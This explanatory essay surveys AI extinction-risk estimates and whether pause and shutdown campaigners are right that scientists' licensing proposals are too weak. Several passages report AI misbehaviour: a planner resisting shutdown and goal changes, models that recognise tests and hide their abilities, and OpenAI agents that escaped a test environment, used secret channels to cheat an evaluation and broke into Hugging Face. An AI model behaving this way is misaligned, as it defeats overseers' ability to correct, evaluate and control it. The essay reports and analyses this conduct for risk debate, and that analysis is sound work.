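# Critiques from pause and shutdown advocates that scientists' demands on AI are too weak

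## Who gives high odds of catastrophe, what they have asked for, and who wants a halt

Since 2023, several scientists who founded modern artificial intelligence, and some executives who sell it, have put the chance that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe at ten per cent or more. They have mostly asked governments for moderate measures: licensing, under which a developer needs permission before training or releasing certain models; tests for dangerous abilities; and laws requiring companies to publish their safety plans. A smaller group of campaigners thinks such rules are far too weak for a danger of that size and wants a halt, meaning a stop of any length and on any terms to the development of more capable AI. The best known of these campaigners is Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California.

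Both camps cite a one-sentence statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, signed it. So did Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, and Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed, as did Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The statement contains no policy proposal, so someone could sincerely sign it whether they wanted a modest testing law or a worldwide halt.

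### Why AI might escape control

Loss of control means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways that people cannot correct or stop. The worry is mostly about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and it starts from how engineers make AI systems. To make a language model, they run an algorithm that adjusts billions of numbers until the output scores well, rather than writing the model's behaviour line by line. Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that nobody can then tell from the finished numbers what behaviour they encode.

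*The Problem*, an introduction to the subject from MIRI (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), uses the example of the chess program Stockfish, which need not have any feelings about winning to respond to every obstacle with a new plan for winning. Companies are trying to build AI that shows the same persistence in long real-world tasks, because persistence is useful. But for a capable enough planner, human interference is another obstacle. Being shut down or given a different goal would make its current goal less likely to be achieved, so the system would tend to resist both, even without anything like a survival instinct.

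None of this would matter much if the system had the right goal, but training checks what a system does, and several different goals can produce the same good behaviour. MIRI's writers expect training to give systems rough substitutes for the intended goal, much as evolution gave humans a taste for sugar that no longer serves their health. Engineers correct such faults in weak systems by trial and error, but they might get only one try with a system strong enough to resist correction. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their more capable successors, could quickly produce such a system.

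Christiano has a similar worry but relies less on theory. In *Paul Christiano*, a November interview (Patel, 2026), he says that better grading of models' work should help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of letting people control a superintelligence.

The International AI Safety Report of 2026, an expert review, found that current systems could not cause such a loss of control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). In July 2026, however, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (programs that take actions on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without authorisation. In The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio calls this kind of autonomous action the central threat.

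### The numbers and what they cover

A stated extinction probability, or "p(doom)", is the chance a person publicly gives that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Axios notes that some speakers mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. No one calculates these figures from data. Hinton has called them gut feelings and "a wild guess", and told the *Guardian* in October 2026 that the point of giving a number was to convey that something extremely serious could really happen.

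Many AI researchers beyond the famous few also give high odds of catastrophe. In a 2022 survey of 738 researchers from two leading AI conferences, 48 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page in the online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, cites that survey and collects individual estimates. The wider public mostly learned of such estimates in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human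 control. Others put the odds far lower, including Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

Hinton has given the same odds for different events. In 2024 he personally put the existential threat at more than 50 per cent, although he has also offered 10 per cent over twenty years as a reasonable figure for advising governments. By mid-2025 he was speaking of a "10% to 20% chance that these things will take over", as quoted in Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. In October 2026 he gave the same range for human extinction over the coming decades, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese report on the *Guardian* interview. His timeline has also shortened. He told the BBC in September that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or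 less, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿* (2026). In his most recent answer, to Kennedy (2026) in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, he gave no number. Meanwhile, his requests have become stronger, and in October he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*.

Christiano, who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026 but gives his odds as a private citizen, defines what he is estimating more exactly. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would have as little success as a private person opposing the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition does not require it. In lectures in Toronto that November, he put the chance of a takeover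 within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development goes as fast as possible, according to Wells (2026), *Driverless*. In 2023 he had estimated different outcomes, giving a 20 per cent chance that most humans die within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46 per cent chance that humanity has irreversibly spoiled its future by then. In Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, he makes the narrow demand that laboratories stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he says would take months and possibly a year.

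Bengio has not repeated his 2023 figure in recent interviews. In January 2026 he told *Fortune* (Goldman, 2026) that his new research on safe AI had made him more hopeful "by a big margin". By September he was saying that humanity was losing control of AI, and he addressed the UN Security Council on the subject the same year. When Russell writes about the odds, he cites what the company heads have said.

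Amodei's best-known estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome is 25 per cent, and he has also given a range of 10 to 25 per cent. In January 2026 he criticised the campaigners in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), writing that some of the least sensible voices of 2023 and 2024 had called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. Eight months later he said "We need to slow down" in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

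| Person | Latest statement | Wording | What it covers | Main policy request | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | October 2026: 10–20%. November 2026: no number | "a significant chance" (November) | Human extinction; "coming decades" in October, no period in November | A global body to contain AI | 凤凰网; Kennedy |
| Yoshua Bengio | 2023: about 20%. September 2026: no number | "around, like, 20 percent probability that it turns out catastrophic" (2023) | Any catastrophe; no period | Treaties and institutions like those for nuclear arms | *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*; The Korea Times |
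| Stuart Russell | 2025: no number of his own | "a significant probability of causing human extinction" (his account of the chief executives' view) | Human extinction; no period | Licensing, with developers bearing the burden of proving safety | *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026: about 10% | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year" | AI takeover within one year; higher if developers go at full speed | A stop to work on training algorithms until security improves | Patel |
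| Dario Amodei | 2025: 25% | "really, really badly" | An unspecified bad outcome; no period | Transparency laws; since September 2026, a slower pace | Axios; CBS News |

The periods in the table matter as much as the percentages. Hinton's range, spread evenly over twenty years, comes to between 0.5 and 1.1 per cent a year, while Christiano's figure is about 10 per cent for a single year. Some of the gap arises because a takeover is a broader event than extinction, but most of it probably reflects how near Christiano thinks superintelligence is. He gives it about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if nobody slows down.

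### Yudkowsky's near-certainty

Yudkowsky gives much higher odds. He once told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that Roose had a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI, a remark Kraus thinks is overconfident. In *The Problem*, MIRI's research leadership puts the likelihood of extinction at "upward of 90%".

However, that second figure applies only if governments make no aggressive policy response soon. Hinton's and Bengio's numbers have no such condition, and presumably allow for some chance that people will act in time. Yudkowsky and Soares object to single p(doom) figures because a person who thinks the world cannot prevent disaster and a person who thinks it can but won't may give the same number. The closest comparison is Christiano's coin-flip estimate, which also assumes that nobody slows AI development. It is well below 90 per cent, though it covers only three years.

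The rest of the gap is disagreement about the facts, which Kraus traces to three open questions: how hard it is to give a superintelligence the intended goals, whether a system with the wrong goals would actually defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds one. Yudkowsky and Soares confidently give pessimistic answers to all three. Someone who is unsure about each can easily arrive at an estimate between 10 and 25 per cent.

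### Pause, shutdown and ban

Campaigners for a halt differ over when it should end. A pause ends once developers meet stated safety conditions, or after a set time. A shutdown, in Yudkowsky's sense, is an indefinite worldwide halt to developing more capable general AI, with no set date or conditions for resuming. A permanent ban is meant never to end, whereas a shutdown leaves open the possibility of resuming. MIRI's writers expect that safe ways to build such systems exist in principle, but they regard finding them as a long-term hope, well beyond what researchers could manage in the near future.

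MIRI is by far the oldest of the groups. Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, at first to bring about superintelligence. He soon turned to its dangers, and for most of two decades the institute worked on the technical problem of giving AI the intended goals. In 2022, in what was ostensibly an April Fools' joke, he announced that the problem would not be solved and that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". The institute has since focused on persuading the public and governments. Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international treaty under which states would monitor most of the world's high-performance AI chips and shut down all research that could lead to superintelligence.

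Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023. Its volunteers hold protests and lobby politicians for a treaty that would stop the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers can show that these systems are safe and under democratic control. This would be a pause rather than a permanent ban, but the conditions are demanding enough that it could last a very long time.

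ControlAI, which Andrea Miotti founded in London, also dates from 2023. It mainly lobbies legislators to prohibit superintelligence while leaving specialised AI tools alone. Its 2024 plan would have prohibited building superintelligence for twenty years, not permanently.

StopAI, which activists in the San Francisco Bay Area started in 2024, is the most radical in both aim and method. It wants governments to ban superintelligence permanently, and its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in acts of civil disobedience.

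Campaigners for a halt argue that the scientists ask for less than their own risk estimates justify, and this argument does not depend on accepting Yudkowsky's odds. Yudkowsky and Soares think even a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone is far more than enough to justify closing the whole field at once. By that standard, someone who puts the chance at 10 or 25 per cent and then requests a disclosure law is asking for too little. Bengio said in 2025 that even a 1 per cent chance of such a catastrophe is "not acceptable", in an interview that Futurism's *Final Destination* quotes.

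## Whether a ten per cent risk of extinction calls for a halt

Campaigners for a halt often compare AI to an unsafe aeroplane. PauseAI's *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI* cites an average estimate among AI researchers of a 14 per cent chance that superintelligence leads to "very bad outcomes" such as extinction, and asks whether the reader would board a test flight with the same chance of crashing. Axios made a similar comparison in September 2026, imagining a safety chief at Boeing who gives the next generation of aircraft one-in-ten odds of catastrophe. Hardly anyone would fly on those terms, and the campaigners think people should judge AI in the same way. Set out in steps, this proportionality argument is:

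1. If companies keep developing more capable AI, there is at least a 10 per cent chance that it will kill everyone.
2. The benefits of AI do not justify imposing a risk anywhere near that size on the whole world.
3. So development should not continue unless something first cuts the risk to a small fraction of its present level.
4. Only a halt would cut it that much. Licensing, testing and disclosure would leave most of it in place.
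5. So anyone who accepts the 10 per cent figure should demand a halt.

Someone could accept the first three steps and still ask only for licensing. They might reject step 4 because they think strict licensing would be enough. Or they might agree that a halt would be best but expect governments to refuse it, and so prefer to push for something governments might do.

For step 2, multiplying the about 8 billion people alive by a 10 per cent risk gives 800 million expected deaths. This is an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. In the simplest version of the argument, AI kills either everyone or no one, so the average is not a prediction of how many people will die. But it allows a comparison with other dangers, and it is about ten times the death toll of the Second World War.

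### The limits for reactors and aircraft

Regulators of dangerous industries already put numbers on the risks they will accept. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wants the yearly chance of core damage, including a meltdown, to stay below one in 10,000 for a new reactor, and that of a large release of radioactivity to stay below one in a million. These are goals for reactor safety in general, and the NRC has warned in a policy paper against using them to decide particular licences. In 2026 the NRC was also revising its regulations wholesale.

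Aviation authorities measure risk per hour of flight. The International Federation of Airworthiness attributes about a tenth of accidents to faults in aircraft systems, or four accidents in every 10 million flight hours. The safety objective is fewer than one in the same number of hours. A typical large aircraft has perhaps 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, so the usual limit for each is a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion flight hours. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also describes the strictest category in words. Under its *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024), an "extremely improbable" failure is one that nobody expects to happen in the entire working life of all aeroplanes of that type.

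| Event | Highest acceptable chance | Unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage in a new reactor | 1 in 10,000 | Per reactor per year | NRC |
| Large radioactive release from a new reactor | 1 in 1 million | Per reactor per year | NRC |
| Accident from any fault in an aircraft's systems | 1 in 10 million | Per flight hour | International Federation of Airworthiness |
| Accident from one particular fault | 1 in 1 billion | Per flight hour | International Federation of Airworthiness |

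Comparing these with AI requires converting both to annual risks. A person who flew 100 hours a year in aircraft whose systems were exactly at the limit would have a one-in-100,000 chance each year of being in such an accident. Hinton's figure of 10 per cent over twenty years is about one in 200 a year.

Stuart Russell regularly compares the risk from AI with the risk people accept from nuclear power. The journalist Tanit Koch reports in *Germansplaining* that Russell told a conference in Munich in January 2026 that people accept a one-in-a-million yearly risk of a nuclear meltdown and might accept a one-in-100-million risk of extinction. Since some company heads put the risk of extinction nearer one in ten, Russell concluded that they were off by a factor of 10 million. A month earlier, in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Russell put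 the acceptable chance of a meltdown at one in ten million a year and called AI systems "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

Russell's figures are loose. One in a million is the NRC's goal for a large release, and its goal for core damage is a hundred times less strict. The factor of 10 million also seems to compare a yearly limit with a risk that covers many years. When both are yearly, one in 200 is about 500,000 times one in 100 million, a ratio within the range Russell gave in December. These corrections make little practical difference, because even the core-damage goal is 50 times stricter than one in 200, and core damage is far less harmful than human extinction.

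But governments license reactors and aircraft rather than ban them, and Russell first put the comparison to US senators as a case for licensing. *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023) called further progress towards human-level AI with current safety methods "an unacceptable risk", and proposed that developers prove to regulators that a system is safe before they release it, as makers of reactors, aircraft and medicines must. At a minimum, they would have to show that the system would not copy itself onto other computers or break into them. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) reports that a former OpenAI safety lead also argued for regulation when comparing AI to nuclear power in October 2026, and wanted "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" before companies release frontier models, the most capable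 general-purpose systems of the day.

How much such a licence differs from a halt depends on the standard of proof. In February 2026 Russell urged governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", NDTV reports. If a government set the level for extinction at one in 100 million, no developer could currently show that a superintelligence would meet it, so the licence would work as a pause until one could. Russell seems comfortable with that, since he also signed an October 2025 letter calling for a ban on superintelligence. But a rule that applied only to release would still let a company train a dangerous system and use it internally.

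### Häggström on risking everyone's life

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Olle Häggström (2025), a mathematical statistician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, argues that AI companies should stop, without first setting an exact limit on acceptable risk. He imagines sitting in a taxi with two close relatives as a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, and any sane passenger would decline.

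The paper compares this driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. The cases differ in that nobody knows the true probability of catastrophe from an AI model, the stakes are vastly larger, and the driver at least asked the passengers. Häggström thinks each difference gives Altman more reason for restraint than the driver had.

The difference in stakes is less clear-cut than that, because the possible benefits are also much larger. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has cited these benefits to defend taking some risk. In 2023 he proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction at which a person would still go ahead with AI, and gave 2 per cent as his own. He reasoned that many other things already threaten humanity, and AI might save it from them. Häggström does not give a figure for the parameter but puts it far below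 the present risk, which is well into double digits according to the paper.

Even Aaronson's 2 per cent is only a fifth of the risk in step 1. Someone who rejects step 2 at 10 per cent would have to think that a world without advanced AI is about as dangerous, or that the benefits are worth a one-in-ten chance of human extinction. Either position is harder to defend against a pause, which would only delay the benefits, than against a permanent ban, which would give up those that depend on superintelligence.

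Häggström adds that a limit like Aaronson's cannot apply to each new model separately. If every release had a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases, and the leading companies together could release that many models in a few years.

A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths, which is a lot for a single product. But multiplying very small probabilities by enormous losses can produce absurd advice, as in Pascal's wager, where the slightest chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. Counting future generations makes the problem worse. With the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> possible future people, the same one-in-a-million chance comes to 10 billion expected deaths. Häggström's paper therefore leaves future people out and does not treat the 8,000 expected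 deaths as decisive. This problem is much less of a concern when the risk is 10 per cent, since people act on one-in-ten odds all the time.

Consent is harder to apply here than the taxi example suggests. A doctor needs each patient's agreement, but if every person on Earth could veto large engineering projects, nobody could build any. Häggström instead asks for collective consent, given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He saw nothing like this happening in 2025.

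Häggström concludes that building ever more powerful AI without meaningful safety guarantees is morally impermissible, and that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy a system. The companies should stop, but given their incentives they are unlikely to do so just because someone asks. In Fortune (2026), Russell says much the same of the main chief executives. He thinks they all want to "disarm" but cannot do so "unilaterally", because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. Häggström's answer is "fierce regulation", first in the United States and then through binding international agreements. The paper does not specify whether that means a ban or a very strict licence, or how anyone would get governments to agree. It supports step 3 well, but steps 4 and 5 much less.

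### Comparing a ban with licensing

A high chance of disaster justifies drastic measures to avoid it, but it also makes small reductions in the risk valuable. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, notes that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent would save more than eight million lives in expectation. Gowers offered this as a reason for mathematicians to work on AI safety, a far more modest step than a halt. By the same arithmetic, a licensing law that lowered the risk by half a percentage point would save 40 million. The 800 million deaths expected from a ten per cent risk are therefore a reason to do something, but they are not enough to decide which measure to ask for.

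Choosing among the measures also requires estimates of how much of the risk each would remove if governments adopted it and how likely governments are to adopt it.

Expected cut in risk = starting risk × share of the risk removed × chance of adoption

Suppose the starting risk is 20 per cent. A ban would remove 90 per cent of that risk and has a 2 per cent chance of adoption, while licensing would remove 10 per cent of it and has a 40 per cent chance. These inputs, like the others in this comparison, are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

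- Ban: 20% × 90% × 2% = 0.36 percentage points
- Licensing: 20% × 10% × 40% = 0.8 percentage points

Licensing saves 64 million lives in expectation, more than twice the ban's total of about 29 million. The ban would save more if its chance of adoption were above about 4.4 per cent. That threshold does not depend on the starting risk, which multiplies the expected lives saved by both measures equally. Raising p(doom) from 10 to 50 per cent therefore makes each measure five times as valuable without changing which one saves more.

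| Illustrative case | Expected cut from ban (points) | Expected cut from licensing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Starting risk of 10% | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Ban has a 5% chance of adoption | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Licensing removes 1% of the risk | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Ban removes 30% of the risk | 0.12 | 0.80 |

The starting risk cancels only because the formula ignores any harm a policy would do. Suppose that a ban, by holding back medicine and economic growth, did as much harm as an extra percentage point of extinction risk. With a starting risk of 20 per cent, the ban would remove 18 points and do one point's worth of harm, which is clearly worthwhile. With a starting risk of 1 per cent, it would remove only 0.9 points and do the same harm, so the world would be slightly better off without it. A high p(doom) can therefore show that a ban would do more good than harm, but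 not that a ban is the best thing to campaign for.

Critics of licensing mostly dispute the assumption that it would remove 10 per cent of the risk. With the other inputs unchanged, licensing beats the ban only if it removes more than 4.5 per cent. A licence has to rest on evidence, usually from evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. Häggström thinks that current evaluations would fail on the systems that matter most. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and a clever enough model could recognise a test and hide its abilities. Testers also have to run the model, which is already dangerous if it is good at manipulating people. If that is right, licensing might work well against lesser dangers and still do almost nothing about superintelligence. If licensing removed only 1 per cent of the risk, a ban would need less than a half per cent chance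 of adoption to beat it.

This may be why people with a very high p(doom) tend to want a halt, even though the starting risk cancels out. Yudkowsky is nearly certain of disaster largely because he thinks nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the intended goals. Anyone who believes that will also expect little from licensing, because a regulator would have no safe design to approve. This doubt about licensing, rather than the high p(doom) itself, leads them to prefer a ban.

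The assumption that a ban would remove 90 per cent of the risk is also open to doubt. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne treat a worldwide ban as one of four ways humanity might survive powerful AI, but they think it would be hard to achieve. People would have to agree that AI threatens their existence, and even then many would gain by continuing to develop it, in a race that no one could safely quit unless others did too. The line between permitted and forbidden research would be unclear. States would also have to keep supporting the ban for it to protect humanity for thousands of years, the period the philosophers consider. A ban that states evaded or dropped after a few years might remove 30 per cent of the risk or less, unless researchers used the time to make AI safe.

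Campaigners can also ask for both measures, but asking for one may change the odds of the other. Suppose governments adopt the ban, or licensing, or neither. If licensing keeps its 40 per cent chance, asking for both cuts the expected risk by 1.16 points (0.36 from the ban and 0.8 from licensing). If the call for a ban makes licensing look moderate and raises its chance to 50 per cent, the cut is 1.36 points. But if the call for a ban puts legislators off regulating AI at all, and the chance of licensing falls to 20 per cent, the cut is 0.76 points, slightly less than from asking for licensing alone. Asking for both is better as long as the chance of licensing stays above 22 per cent. A licensing law could also raise the odds of a later ban by giving regulators the staff and legal powers it would need, or lower them by letting legislators feel that they had dealt with the problem.

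A scientist deciding what to say in public needs a slightly different calculation, based on how much speaking up would change each measure's chances. If a joint call from leading scientists would raise the ban's chance from 2 to 3 per cent, it would cut the expected risk by 0.18 points. If the same effort would raise licensing's chance from 40 to 45 per cent, it would cut the expected risk by 0.1 points. On these figures the scientists should ask for the ban, even though licensing came out ahead in the original comparison. Campaigners for a halt can fairly add that a ban may look unlikely partly because so few prominent scientists have asked for one.

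### Whether the probabilities mean anything

Step 1 depends on personal estimates. In *We're all going to die?*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026) thinks that people who make such estimates confuse risk with uncertainty. People face risk when they know how likely each outcome is, as in a lottery, and uncertainty when they have no past cases from which to work out the odds, as is plainly so with human extinction by AI. Treating 10 per cent like lottery odds therefore creates "an illusion of precision". Gunitsky does not object to such figures if everyone understands that they express personal confidence, and accepts that even a tiny chance of extinction would still be worth discussing.

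The objection does weaken the arithmetic. If 10 per cent only expresses great uncertainty, then the figure of 800 million expected deaths is no more solid. The comparison between a ban and licensing has the same weakness, because the chance of adoption and the share of risk removed are also guesses. But this uncertainty does not mean that development should go ahead. Aviation regulators face a smaller version of the same problem. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, a guide to certifying aircraft systems, explains that so many different things can lead to an emergency evacuation that nobody can work out the probability of each. For some evacuation equipment, the FAA therefore requires particular design features or specific demonstrations of reliability instead, and the manufacturer still has to satisfy the regulator. On this model, not knowing the odds of extinction would be a reason to demand more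 evidence from AI developers.

Dividing an estimate into parts also makes it easier to check. Cappelen and colleagues consider four ways humanity could survive: science never produces AI powerful enough to threaten it, such AI is banned, powerful AI has goals that leave people unharmed, or people reliably detect and disable the systems that would harm them. Humanity dies out only if all four fail. Someone who gives each a 50 per cent chance of failing, assuming the earlier ones have failed, gets a p(doom) of about 6 per cent. To get down to Russell's one in 100 million, they would have to be 99 per cent sure of each. That is a lot of confidence to have in four predictions about a new technology, and the philosophers think it puts the burden of proof on optimists. An estimate of 1 per cent requires only about 68 per cent confidence in each.

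Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, objects that the figures leave both the danger and the outcome undefined. Risk analysts commonly multiply the chance of a hazard by the value and vulnerability of what is exposed to it. In this debate the hazard is just "AI", which Benthall finds far too vague, and it is unclear what could be "similarly bad" to extinction.

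The vagueness about outcomes matters more for some outcomes than for others. Researchers writing in Scientific American found it hard to see how AI could kill everyone with nuclear weapons, although they considered pandemics a plausible extinction threat. Even a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, but nearly 8 billion would still die, so the expected deaths would hardly change. If half of someone's 10 per cent estimate consisted of takeovers that most people survived, however, the expected deaths would fall from 800 million to about 400 million. Cappelen and colleagues exclude a mere loss of political control from their definition of doom, whereas Christiano's estimate includes it.

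The founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, attack step 1 more directly. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's book contains almost no evidence. The book cites cases of AI systems blackmailing people, cheating on coding tasks and flattering users as signs of alien drives, but Barnett and colleagues object that humans do all of these things. They add that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour is weak evidence about a system trained to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues say this makes the theory impossible to test, and compare it to treating a colleague's home-made biscuits as part of a poisoning plot.

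They also reject the comparison between training and evolution. Natural selection can adjust only an animal's genes, which hold very little of what its brain learns, while training directly adjusts every parameter in a network. They therefore expect developers to get roughly the behaviour they train for. They also see no reason to think engineers will get only one try, because they expect AI to pass through a long middle stage in which it can resist control in some circumstances but cannot defeat humanity. Developers can use that time to find and fix problems, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

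This is a serious reply to someone who thinks disaster nearly certain. It is much weaker against a 10 per cent estimate, which already allows for a 90 per cent chance that things turn out well, perhaps for the reasons that Barnett and colleagues give. The industrial limits also require evidence of safety, which a lack of evidence for doom does not provide.

The Hugging Face break-in, which came eight months after Barnett and colleagues' essay, provides newer evidence. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and communicated over secret channels to cheat on an evaluation. Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* describes this as something that experts had not expected for decades, if ever. The incident makes it harder to maintain that people rarely catch AI systems plotting. But the agents were trying to get a better score, and people found out in time to respond.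 Barnett and colleagues had called this kind of fault a plausible risk, and they expect the middle stage to go roughly this way. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the incident shows nothing about a system strong enough to resist correction.

The underlying disagreement is about the burden of proof. Barnett and colleagues want evidence of danger before anyone gives up the benefits of AI, while Häggström and Russell want evidence of safety before anyone releases a system. Requiring evidence of danger works well enough for most products, because people can learn from accidents. It is much harder to defend for a system that might kill everyone, because nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

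## The six-month pause letter and the call for licensing in 2023

The first widely noticed demand for a halt came in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute has counted 31,810 signatures. Bengio signed on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, an announcement from Mila, the Montreal research institute he founded. Russell and Elon Musk also signed, but Hinton, who still worked for Google, did not.

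The signatories wanted all the main developers to pause, publicly and in a way that outsiders could check. If the companies did not agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, enforced by outside auditors, so that any system built under them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue. The signatories also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and legal liability for harm.

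The letter combines a short deadline with a very high standard of proof, and the signatories did not specify what should happen if six months passed before anyone met that standard. The words "at least" allow for a longer pause, but nobody was responsible for deciding when it should end. The signatories also gave no way to measure whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4", and a laboratory might find out only after training it.

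### Yudkowsky's reply in TIME

Yudkowsky replied on 29 March in an essay for *TIME*. He thought a six-month moratorium would be better than none, and said he respected the people who had signed the letter. He had not signed it, because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little.

Researchers took more than 60 years to get from the first idea of artificial intelligence to the systems of 2023. Yudkowsky thought that making superhuman AI safe, even just in the sense that it does not kill everyone, could easily take half as long, or about 30 years. That is 60 times as long as the proposed pause. That December, Bourgon (2023) told US senators in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* that the problem might take several generations to solve.

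The 30-year estimate rests on a loose comparison, because the time people took to build capable AI is poor evidence of how long they will need to make it safe. Researchers forbidden to build larger systems might also learn slowly, since engineers usually find faults by building things. But six months looks short even if making AI safe takes only five years. The signatories wanted to use the pause for a smaller task, writing rules for later development, and they might have managed that, but Yudkowsky objected that nobody knew what the rules should require.

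His second argument was that engineers would get only one try, because a failed first attempt at superhuman AI would kill everyone who could have learned from it. A safety method would therefore have to work the first time, on a system more capable than any its designers had tested. Barnett and colleagues reject this argument, but Bengio accepts a milder form of it. That July, he told the Senate that "we may only have a few chances" to get the goals of superhuman AI right.

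If both arguments hold, a pause with a fixed end only delays the disaster. Yudkowsky asked instead for:

- an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces
- the closure of all the large clusters of chips on which companies train their best systems
- a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, which would fall over the years
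- tracking of every such chip sold
- enforcement by force if necessary, up to an air strike on a data centre in a country that refused to comply.

He would have liked to exempt systems trained only on biology, which could help medicine, but was ready to drop the exemption if it complicated the agreement.

The ceiling on computing power has to fall because training methods improve. Suppose each year developers need half as much computing power as the year before to reach a given level of ability. After three years, a fixed ceiling would permit a system that would originally have needed eight times as much, so the ceiling would have to drop to an eighth of its starting value to keep the same limit on ability.

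The air strike proposal got most of the attention, and many readers called the essay an incitement to violence. Yudkowsky was describing how states should enforce an agreement as a last resort, much as they might act against a laboratory breeding lethal viruses, and he has repeatedly opposed violence by individuals. He did not propose using nuclear weapons, but he wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. That follows if a large enough run would almost certainly kill everyone, since a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. It is much less clear if the risk is 10 per cent, which would have to be weighed against the chance of the strike starting a war.

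### What Bengio and Russell asked the Senate for

The laboratories did not pause. On 25 July 2023, four days after seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, Bengio, Russell and Amodei testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, called those commitments unenforceable and proposed licensing companies that do high-risk AI development. He compared the industry to a gold rush and told the witnesses, of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen," according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the official record of the hearing.

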